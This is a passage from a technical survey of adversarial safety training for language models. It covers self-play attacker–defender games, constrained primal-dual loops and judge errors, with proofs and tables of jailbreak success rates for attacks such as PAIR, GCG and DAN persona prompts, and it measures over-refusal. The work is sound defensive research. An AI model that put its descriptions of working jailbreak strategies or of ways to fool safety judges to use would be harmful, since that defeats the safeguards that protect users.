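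| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | refusal | $a+b$ |
| Harmful | harmless answer without a refusal | $a-b$ |
| Harmful | harmful answer | $-a-b$ |
| Benign | harmless answer | $a+b$ |
| Benign | refusal | $a-b$ |
| Benign | harmful answer | $b-a$ |

If every seed were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward. With half the prompts benign, a defender that always refuses averages $a$, while one that tells the two kinds apart averages $a+b$. A harmful answer to a benign prompt earns less than a refusal only if $a>b$.

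Both roles also earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another if its rewritten prompt stays in the seed's class, harmful or benign. Because the same weights receive opposite signals from the two roles, training normalizes the rewards for each role separately. The full method also includes ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 of the starting model's own answers to preserve its conversational quality.

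### The equilibrium theorem

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt.

Write $\rho$ for the attacker, $\pi$ for the defender and $u(x,y)$ for the defender's payoff, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. An unsafe response has payoff $-1$, a refusal 0, and any other safe response at least 0. Let $V(\rho,\pi)$ be the average payoff, and let $(\rho^*,\pi^*)$ be an equilibrium. The proof works by contradiction:

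1. Suppose that $\pi^*$ gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$.
2. An attacker that always sends $x_0$ holds the defender to $-1$. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so $V(\rho^*,\pi^*)\le-1$.
3. A defender that refuses everything gets at least 0 against any attacker, including $\rho^*$.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to constant refusal, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

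The argument depends on the policy that always refuses, which meets the worst-case constraint without any training. That policy can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only a request for which no response scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses every prompt cannot do better by changing, and the attacker cannot lower the payoff below zero. The theorem therefore allows a defender that is safe but useless, and the benign seeds are meant to steer training away from it.

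A further problem is that language models sample their responses. The proof in the paper's appendix treats the defender as giving one response per prompt. With sampled responses, the same steps show only that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}[u(x,y)]\;\ge\;V(\rho^*,\pi^*)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

This has the form of the worst-case constraint $C(x)\le d$, with $-u$ as the cost and $d=0$. It applies to every prompt, but good responses can offset harmful ones to the same prompt. If a response scores $+0.5$ with probability 0.8 and $-1$ with probability 0.2, the average is $+0.2$, which satisfies the constraint even though one response in five is harmful.

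This can happen at an exact equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, where a refusal is the best possible response, and the defender refuses it. On prompt B, the defender responds with the mixture just described. The attacker won't switch to B, because that would raise the defender's payoff from 0 to 0.2. The defender gains nothing by improving its response to B, because the attacker never sends it.

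If safe responses can earn 1 and unsafe ones earn $-1$, up to half of the responses to a prompt could be harmful. A larger penalty lowers this limit. If an unsafe response earns $-M$, the harmful share is at most $1/(1+M)$, so holding it to 1% requires $M=99$.

### How training differs from the theorem

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. In theory, an approximate equilibrium is almost as good, because if neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies, the average payoff on every prompt is at least $-2\epsilon$. But the attacker can switch to any prompt, so confirming that $\epsilon$ is small requires knowing how the defender does on its worst prompt. Late in training, the defender gave harmless responses to nearly all prompts from the attacker it trained with. PAIR nevertheless succeeded on 10.8% of requests against the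 finished Qwen2.5-14B model, which shows that the attacker had failed to find better prompts that were available to it.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker has to rewrite a given seed, and it incurs a KL penalty of 0.01 per nat for moving away from the starting model. If it always sends one prompt to which the starting model gives probability $e^{-300}$, the penalty is 3, which is more than the whole range of payoffs in the theorem. (At 3 nats per token, that prompt is 100 tokens long.) Sharing weights with the defender restricts the attacker further, since an update that makes the defender more cautious can also make the attacker more cautious. The attacker refused 25.27% of its rewriting tasks with Llama3.1-8B, but at most 0.11% with each of the three Qwen models.

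"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard labels a harmful response harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so the training does nothing to remove it. Liu and colleagues also trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and the model still improved on tests that WildGuard scored. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from fooling one classifier, though two classifiers can mislabel the same harmful responses.

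The rewards for format and for staying in the seed's class break the zero-sum structure. The appendix deals with this by treating them as constraints on which policies are allowed, and claims that the theorem then holds unchanged. Two steps of the proof fail, however:

- Allowed attackers must still be able to produce benign prompts, which excludes the one that always sends $x_0$. Running the argument seed by seed can repair this step, but only for prompts that count as valid rewritings of some seed.
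- Allowed defenders must not refuse benign queries, which excludes the one that always refuses. The proof would need another defender that is safe on every prompt and still answers every benign one. If each prompt is clearly harmful or clearly benign, some unrestricted policy does this, but a particular network may not be able to represent it.

In any case, training uses finite rewards instead of hard constraints, so it solves the constrained game only approximately.

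### Results of self-play

On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 37.2% and of HarmBench's precomputed jailbreaks from 13.1% to 6.4%. The model answered 96.3% of XSTest's innocent questions, slightly more than before, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 36.9% to 38.1%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% matches Llama3.1-8B's result on harmful requests without a jailbreak, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

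Self-RedTeam gave smaller gains against attacks that adapt to the model's responses. PAIR's success rate halved, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66% on a sample of 50 behaviours. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its training did not include multi-turn attacks.

To find out how much the attacker contributes, Liu and colleagues trained a defender alone, with the same reinforcement learning and the same extra fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate against this defender, then against the one trained by self-play.

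| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% → 53.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 32.8% → 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% → 48.9% | 15.9% → 16.1% | 21.4% → 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% → 37.2% | 8.4% → 6.4% | 10.4% → 10.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.9% → 21.4% | 13.7% → 14.4% | 23.0% → 23.9% |

(DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of human-written jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules.)

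Self-play helped every time on WildJailbreak, which comes from the same dataset as the seeds. Results were mixed on HarmBench, and the attacker made no useful difference on DAN. The baseline seems to have trained only on plain seeds, so even the WildJailbreak gain may come from training on any rewritten prompts rather than from an attacker that adapts.

The extra fine-tuning makes the model less resistant to jailbreaks. Without it, self-play brought Qwen2.5-14B down to 27.2% on WildJailbreak and 4.0% on DAN, but the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 21.0%. Self-RedTeam has no threshold $d$ or multiplier $\lambda$, so the developer has to balance safety and helpfulness by hand.

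There is better evidence that attacks become more varied when the defender is trained too. An attacker facing a frozen defender can keep repeating the first strategy that works. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a frozen defender, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from it and about 250 from the self-play attacker into 35 known strategies. Against the frozen defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same strategy, wrapping the request in a detailed story or setting. In self-play, no strategy accounted for more than 29.8%.

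### A separate attacker with its own goal

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the shared weights and the zero-sum rewards. They argue that a network is unsafe as a defender if it writes effective attacks when asked. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models.

AdvGame's case against zero-sum rewards is that they can encourage the attacker to elicit gibberish. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the topic without giving the dangerous details. (The judge's instructions give a flat refusal only 3 to 5 points out of 10.) Gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good deflection, so an attacker rewarded for any failure of the defender can win by sending prompts that produce it. The defender learns little about jailbreaks from such prompts.

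AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one. Gibberish no longer earns either player a reward, and the attacker has to make harmful requests look benign and benign requests look harmful.

The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than to a zero-sum version of AdvGame. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, so Self-RedTeam's defender would get the full reward for answering a benign prompt with gibberish. If the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, the attacker would get $b-a$, much less than the $a+b$ it gets for a harmful answer.

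Each round of AdvGame goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two prompts for a seed, and a judge rejects any that change the seed's meaning.
2. The defender gives two responses to each remaining prompt.
3. A judge compares the two responses and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are better at comparing responses than at giving them consistent scores.
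4. The judge then compares the two winning responses by the attacker's standard, which decides which prompt was the better attack.
5. Both models train on these preferences with DPO. Moving averages of their weights generate the text for the next round, which makes training more stable.

### Why the attacker matters at all

Paulus and colleagues observe that the best defender doesn't depend on the attacker. The defender maximizes

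$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward implied by the judge's preferences. An unrestricted policy can again treat each prompt separately, with the solution $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. The attacker only decides how much each prompt counts. Whether a prompt makes up 99% of the attacks or 1%, the best response to it is the same. A weak attacker that occasionally sent every prompt would lead to the same defender as a strong one, and so would a zero-sum attacker.

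The attacker must therefore matter because training is finite. With 32 seeds per batch and two prompts per seed, AdvGame trains on at most 64,000 prompts in 1,000 steps. The attacker determines which prompts these are, and the defender has to generalize from them to all the others. In a real network, the weight on each prompt also matters, because the same parameters produce the responses to different prompts.

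This independence also has an exception, suggested in the paper's appendix. The attacker can change the defender's optimum when the same prompt could come from different seeds, because the judge knows the seed but the defender sees only the prompt. For example, "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" could come from a benign seed about safe cleaning or a harmful one about making toxic gas. Answering is the best response if 90% of the question's uses come from the benign seed, but deflecting is better if 90% come from the harmful one.

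AdvGame's equilibrium is unique under these idealized assumptions, but it is not guaranteed to be safe. The optimal defender can still comply when a jailbreak strongly shifts the reference model towards complying and the judge only weakly prefers the deflection. For example, a judge that prefers the deflection 73% of the time implies a reward gap of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, as in the experiments, this gap multiplies the reference model's odds of deflecting by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. If a jailbreak makes the reference model a million times more likely to comply than to deflect, the optimal defender still complies 98% of the time. If the judge preferred the deflection 99% of the time, the gap would be 4.6 and the defender would almost never comply.

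### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran PAIR, TAP (which explores a tree of rewritings) and GCG directly against each finished model, and took the other attacks from fixed lists. The first six rows give attack success rates.

| Test | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
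| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
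| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| ArenaHard (helpfulness) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame resists attacks in ordinary language far better and is more helpful on ArenaHard, which tests models on hard user requests. It has no clear advantage against GCG's unreadable suffixes. Its attacker never writes such text because the KL penalty keeps its output close to natural language. Paulus and colleagues leave those attacks to filters that detect improbable text.

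The trained attacker is useful by itself. With ten prompts per request and no further search, it succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, more than PAIR or TAP did. Against AdvGame's own defender, it succeeded on 11.3%.

The comparison with Self-RedTeam is uneven for two reasons. Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves, and it answered only 72.8% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, while Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6% for theirs. The two teams' figures for the original Llama model agree to within half a percentage point, so the rerun probably produced a worse model. AdvGame could also use far more compute, up to 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 48 hours), whereas Self-RedTeam trained Qwen2.5-7B in about 12 GPU-hours on the same type of chip.

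Paulus and colleagues also changed parts of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, which gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from.

| Version | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average of the weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
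| Reinforcement learning from scores instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

Training the attacker to jailbreak roughly halves the success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak, but it matters less than the judge or the moving average. With an attacker that never improves, AdvGame still does much better than Self-RedTeam. The version of AdvGame that learns from scores keeps the separate models and swapped goals, but its results on HarmBench and DAN are close to Self-RedTeam's. No experiment changes only the zero-sum rewards or only the shared weights. On this evidence, AdvGame's lead comes mostly from how it trains the defender and much less from the design of the game.

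AdvGame's weakest result is on DAN with Llama, where 42% of the prompts still jailbroke the model. Publicly released versions of Llama3-8B trained with circuit breakers and with LAT failed on 1% and 0% of the same prompts, respectively. Persona jailbreaks like these have circulated openly for years, but the Llama attacker may have written few of them during training.

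## Enforcing the constraint inside adversarial fine-tuning

Attack searches and trained attackers supply prompts on which the current policy does harm, but the methods that train on these prompts set no limit on that harm. Adding a multiplier gives the developer a threshold again. The limit now applies to the cost under attack:

$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\big[C(\hat{x})\big]\le d.$$

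Here $H$ is a distribution of harmful requests, or seeds, and $\hat{x}$ is the most harmful version of $x$ that the search finds in $N(x)$. The limit still applies to an average, now taken over seeds.

### The adversarial primal-dual loop

One pass through the loop extends the primal-dual loop of Safe RLHF by an attack:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary prompts from $D$ and a batch of seeds from $H$.
2. Attack the current policy by searching $N(x)$ for $\hat{x}$, separately for each seed.
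3. Sample responses to the attacked prompts, score them with the cost model and take the mean, $\hat{C}_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Set $\lambda$ to $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat{C}_{\text{adv}}-d)\big)$.
5. Update the policy to raise the reward on the ordinary prompts and lower $\lambda$ times the cost on the attacked ones, with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, $d=5\%$, $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=2$. If the attacks produce a mean cost of 12%, $\lambda$ rises to 2.7, and the next policy update gives harm more weight.

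Adversarial fine-tuning usually uses a fixed weight instead of a multiplier, such as DAT's weight $w$ on preserving ordinary behaviour. The developer can't tell from $w$ what harm rate will result, so to reach a particular rate they have to train with several weights and compare the finished models. If strong duality holds, some fixed weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem, so the multiplier mainly automates the search for that weight.

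Few published systems seem to combine a multiplier with adversarial prompts. Safe RLHF is probably the closest. Dai and colleagues adjusted the multiplier $\lambda$ throughout training but wrote attacks only between rounds, so the prompts didn't respond to changes in the policy within a round.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained training as a game against an adversary. The adversary chooses the multiplier $\lambda$, while the distribution of starting states, and so of prompts, stays fixed. One of the paper's convergence theorems requires the objective to be strongly concave in the adversary's choice. A Lagrangian is only linear in $\lambda$, so it needs an extra term such as $-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$. With that term, when the cost $C$ exceeds the limit $d$, the adversary's best choice is $\lambda=(C-d)/\mu$, so the solution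 violates the limit by $\mu\lambda$. If $\mu=0.01$ and the problem needs $\lambda=3.3$, the final cost is 3.3 percentage points over the limit.

*RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training attackers, applies the multiplier to the attacker's objective rather than the defender's. The attacker maximizes the toxicity of the target's responses plus an exploration bonus, subject to a limit on gibberish in its prompts.

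### A worked precedent in image classification

DALE, an image-classification method by Robey and colleagues, is the clearest example of the full loop. It limits the loss on unchanged images to at most $\rho$, so its multiplier $\nu$ weights this clean loss.

DALE replaces the search for the single worst perturbation with sampling. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the ideal distribution of perturbations has density

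$$q^*(\delta)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\max\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\mu,\;0\big).$$

Perturbations with a loss below $\mu$ get no probability, and the others get probability in proportion to how far their loss exceeds $\mu$. Suppose there are four possible perturbations, with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8. With $\mu=0$, the worst one gets 70% of the probability and the expected loss is 2.10. With $\mu=0.4$, it gets 92% and the expected loss is 2.63. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $\mu$ approaches the maximum loss and the sampler becomes a search for the worst case.

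The right $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are unknown in practice, so DALE sets $\mu=0$ and samples approximately. It starts from some $\delta$ and repeats

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_S\Big[\delta+\eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big],$$

where $\xi$ is random noise, $T$ sets its strength and $\Pi_S$ moves the result back into the permitted set $S$. Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient search. The network then takes a step to reduce $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\nu L(\theta,x,y)$, and $\nu$ rises or falls with the gap between the mean clean loss and $\rho$. In one run on CIFAR10, the clean loss started above its limit and $\nu$ rose. After several passes through the data the network met the limit, $\nu$ began to fall, and training shifted towards robustness.

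The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10, with 20 steps of gradient search as the attack. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Unchanged images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, $\rho=0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, $\rho=0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% |
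| DALE, $\rho=1.0$ | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, weight fixed at $\nu=0.1$ | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, weight fixed at $\nu=1$ | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the strong results depend on updating $\nu$ during training. Their figures support this only weakly. With $\nu$ fixed at 0.1, the network did better than the $\rho=0.5$ version on both unchanged and attacked images. It came within a point of the $\rho=0.8$ version under attack and did better on unchanged images. They tried no fixed weight between 0 and 0.1, and robustness was highest at the lowest weight they tried. The multiplier's advantage may be mostly practical, since a limit on the loss is easier for a developer to choose than a weight.

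Their theory also supports using a multiplier. If the network is flexible enough, some choice of its parameters meets the limit with slack, and averages over $N$ training images are close to the true averages, then some solution of the empirical problem has a true clean loss of at most $\rho+\zeta(N)$, where the error $\zeta(N)$ shrinks as the training set grows. With a fixed weight, the guarantee covers only the weighted sum of the two losses, so one of them can be much worse than expected.

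Parts of this don't transfer to text. The sampler could only run on embeddings, with the same drawbacks as CAT's search.

The reversed roles of objective and constraint matter more. DALE's multiplier responds to the loss on unchanged images, which can be measured exactly by running the network once per image. If DALE's attack is too weak, the network ends up less robust, but the constraint still holds. For jailbreaks, the constraint itself depends on the attack. The multiplier responds to $\hat{C}_{\text{adv}}$, which can be far below the true worst case, and $\zeta(N)$ does not include that error.

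### How a weak attack lowers the multiplier

CAT's results on Llama3-8B show how large the error can be. Hu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 4% of behaviours, while at least one of their five attacks succeeded on 88%. Their version of CAT has no multiplier, but suppose one had been adjusting the weight on harm with a threshold of 5%, treating the success rate as the cost. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=2$, the two measurements lead to opposite updates:

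$$\text{GCG only: }\;2+10\,(0.04-0.05)=1.9,\qquad\text{all five attacks: }\;2+10\,(0.88-0.05)=10.3.$$

A loop that uses only GCG lowers $\lambda$ when it should raise it fivefold. If the measured rate stayed at 4%, $\lambda$ would reach zero after 20 updates. More likely, the policy would become less careful as $\lambda$ fell, and the loop would settle where GCG succeeds 5% of the time, so the constraint would appear to the developer to hold exactly.

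A lower threshold only partly fixes this. GCG detected about 4.5% of the failures that the full suite found, so keeping the full rate at 5% would require a GCG threshold of roughly 0.23%, or one success per 440 seeds. The share that GCG detects also changes during training, because a policy that learns to resist suffixes can stay just as vulnerable to other attacks.

Random error is less serious than the error from a weak search, which is always in the same direction. If the true rate is 8% and a batch has 32 seeds, about 26% of batches contain at most one success, and $\lambda$ falls after each of them. But other batches contain too many successes, so the random errors tend to cancel.

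With a fixed weight, training at least keeps penalizing harm just as strongly after the measured rate of harm drops. A result from Hu and colleagues suggests that this matters. CAT originally had cut-offs that nearly stopped training on a loss term once it was low enough, and removing them improved robustness.

The other result comes from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which applied Safe RLHF to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 7.5% to 41.3%, compared with 57.3% after training on helpfulness preferences alone. One plausible explanation is that the cost model scored the starting policy below the limit, so $\lambda$ fell and reward dominated the objective, but the comparison doesn't report the values of $\lambda$ needed to confirm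 this.

Taking the highest cost over several different attacks would reduce the error, but would require running them all. A compromise that takes less compute is to train on a fast attack and occasionally set $\lambda$ using a slow, broad evaluation. A developer could also prevent $\lambda$ from decreasing, as RePO does for its penalty weight, but then a single false alarm from the cost model would make the policy permanently more cautious.

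### Oscillating multipliers

The multiplier can overshoot even when the measurements are accurate. A high $\lambda$ trains the policy to refuse, which takes the cost below the limit. Then $\lambda$ falls until the policy becomes too compliant and the cost exceeds the limit, which makes $\lambda$ rise again. *RedRFT* warns that a badly chosen learning rate makes its multiplier oscillate severely.

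Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the cycle with a simple game. One player raises $\sigma xy$ by changing $x$, and the other lowers it by changing $y$. With step size $\alpha$, each round multiplies their distance from the solution at $(0,0)$ by

$$\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}.$$

This is always above 1, so the players spiral outwards. At $\alpha\sigma=0.1$ the distance grows by 0.5% per round, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 145 times as large. In problems of this kind, theory typically guarantees only that the average over all rounds converges, but developers release the model from the last round.

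The KL penalty dampens the cycle, but a small $\beta$ leaves the policy very sensitive to $\lambda$. Li and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, where $\beta=0.05$. The first response has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the optimal solution is the reference policy, with $\lambda=1$. If $\lambda$ drops to 0.9, the best policy gives the first response 76% of the time, and if $\lambda$ rises to 1.1, it does so 5.5% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary primal-dual loop never settled in this example.

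Their remedy, optimistic primal-dual (OPD), first predicts the next policy and multiplier and then uses the predictions to correct the actual update. In the language-model experiment, the policy side is standard PPO, and the multiplier's step uses

$$2g_t-g_{t-1}$$

in place of the current violation $g_t$. If the cost was 3 points over the limit at the last update and is 1 point over it now, the corrected value is $2\times1-3=-1$. The multiplier starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit, which prevents some of the overshoot.

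For unrestricted policies, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. For neural networks, an error remains that depends partly on $p_{\min}$. With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000, $p_{\min}$ cannot exceed about $10^{-450}$, so the guarantee is of little use for text.

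The experiment trained Alpaca-7B with the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. OPD met the limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary loop ended with worse safety. The team deliberately chose large step sizes to make the ordinary loop unstable, including 0.5 for the multiplier, compared with 0.04 in the second round of Safe RLHF. OPD therefore tolerates poor settings better, but it may have little advantage over a well-tuned loop.

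That experiment constrained the average cost over ordinary training prompts. Under attack, the cost would be noisier, and the correction amplifies noise. If the errors in two successive measurements are independent, $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ has $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times the standard deviation of $g_t$. An attacker that finds a new attack can also raise the cost from 4% to 30% in one step. With a 5% limit, the correction then turns a violation of 25 percentage points into one of 51.

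### When the cost model is wrong too

Adversarial search makes errors in the cost model more damaging. A search that maximizes $c$ tends to find prompts where $c$ overstates the harm, and these false positives raise $\lambda$ and train the policy to refuse harmless requests. Harmful responses that $c$ scores as harmless go undetected, as they do with Self-RedTeam's judge. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help with those, because $\lambda$ multiplies a cost that is already too low.

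*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts on which the policy and its reward model both fail. It uses a single reward for safety and helpfulness, with no threshold or multiplier, but its repair method could also apply to a cost model.

1. A language model called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a request. One example has a forensics expert asking how to make a deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. The Mentor also writes a harmful response and a safe one.
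2. The policy answers the request, and a judge scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. Separately, the reward model scores the Mentor's two responses.
3. After a successful attack, the topics, personas, goals and tactics behind it become more likely in later requests. A single success raises an item's weight by up to 40%, subject to a cap.
4. The reward model trains on the cases that fooled it, along with general data.
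5. The policy then trains against the repaired reward model, using the requests that it had answered harmfully.

The order matters because a policy that trains against the old reward model would keep earning reward for the harm that the model overlooks.

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. *ARES* raised the share of HarmBench responses that the judge rated completely safe from 75% to 95%. The same two repairs with a standard safety dataset of 10,800 pairs reached 88%, as did a version of *ARES* that picked its attack components uniformly.

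Repairing only the policy, with 3,000 successful attack prompts, reached 86%. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 samples, so also repairing the reward model probably accounts for a meaningful part of the gain.

A second round of attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases, down from 63.5%. Liang and colleagues take this as validation of the repair, but the second round used the same attack method and categories as training, and they say *ARES* isn't designed to defend against GCG's suffixes. A loop with a 5% threshold would start lowering $\lambda$ at 4.3%, regardless of how often other attacks still succeeded.

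The method also depends on the judge used to find the failures. On 100 sampled responses, three human annotators agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This check rules out gross errors on this kind of request but did not test subtler harms. Finding 4,000 samples took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs, so this kind of repair fits better between training rounds than inside each step.

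### The price in helpfulness

The most visible drawback of adversarial training is over-refusal, or declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Hu and colleagues measured it on XSTest, and their compliance rates correspond to its 250 harmless prompts. The table compares these rates with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training | XSTest, Llama3-8B | MMLU, Llama3-8B | XSTest, Qwen2.5-14B |
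| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.0% | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 45.6% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding search | 53.6% | 64.4% | not tested |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 46.4% |

On Llama3-8B, compliance fell from 0.660 to 0.464 under both CAT and DAT, or from 165 of the 250 prompts to 116. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would miss the loss. The version without embedding search kept more of its compliance, so perturbing the embeddings seems to cause part of the loss.

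Changing the fixed weight can recover some of the lost compliance. Hu and colleagues report that when DAT's compliance was close to the original model's, it was as robust against inpainting as earlier methods. Those methods were weak against inpainting, though, which still succeeded on most behaviours.

The training data also affect the tradeoff between safety and wrong refusals. When Liang and colleagues left out a dataset of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%, while the safety score on StrongREJECT's harmful requests rose from 97% to 99%.

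A constrained loop could limit over-refusal directly. If $B$ is a distribution of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the developer can add the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid x)\big]\le e,$$

with its own multiplier. Like DALE's constraint on clean loss, this one needs no attack search, only sampled responses. If no policy that training can reach meets both limits, the two multipliers will tend to rise together, which warns the developer that the limits conflict.

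### Updates that leave ordinary tasks alone

Niu and colleagues restrict the weight updates instead. Consider one layer of the network that turns an input vector $k$ into $Wk$. They run the starting model on general tasks, collect the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix $K$, and allow only those updates $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K=0$. Then

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK,$$

so the layer's output on those inputs stays the same. If this holds in every layer, the next layer also receives the same inputs as before, and the whole network responds to those texts exactly as it did.

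The method, NSPO, finds the permitted updates by decomposing $KK^\top$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the general tasks use it. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 and removes the rest from every safety gradient. For example, if the general tasks use only the first of two directions and the gradient is $(3,4)$, the update becomes $(0,4)$. A projected gradient never points against the original one, so a small step along it still improves the safety objective unless the projection removes the whole gradient.

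Real tasks use almost every direction at least slightly, so NSPO needs a cut-off above zero and its protection is only approximate. Niu and colleagues report better safety than existing methods on seven benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. They used 40% of a publicly available safety dataset and mixed in no general training data.

The protection covers only what $K$ contains. Maths and code problems contain little information about how the model should answer innocent questions with alarming words, so a model can score high on those tests and still over-refuse.

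The projection can also preserve harmful behaviour. Suppose a jailbreak disguises its request as an ordinary coding task, and the layer's input vector $h$ is a linear combination of the columns of $K$. Then $\Delta h=0$ for every permitted update, so training cannot change that layer's response to the jailbreak. NSPO is therefore less effective against jailbreaks that more closely imitate ordinary tasks.

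### Limits on internal representations

Chen and colleagues leave the weights as they are and enforce constraints while the model writes. Their method, SaP, defines a safe region by a set of linear limits on features of the model's hidden activations:

$$\phi_k^\top f(h)\le\xi_k\qquad\text{for }k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at one layer, $f$ is a small learned encoder, and $K$ is now the number of limits. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each limit defines one face. SaP learns $f$, $\phi_k$ and $\xi_k$ from texts labelled safe or unsafe. The loss pushes safe examples inside every face and each unsafe example outside at least one.

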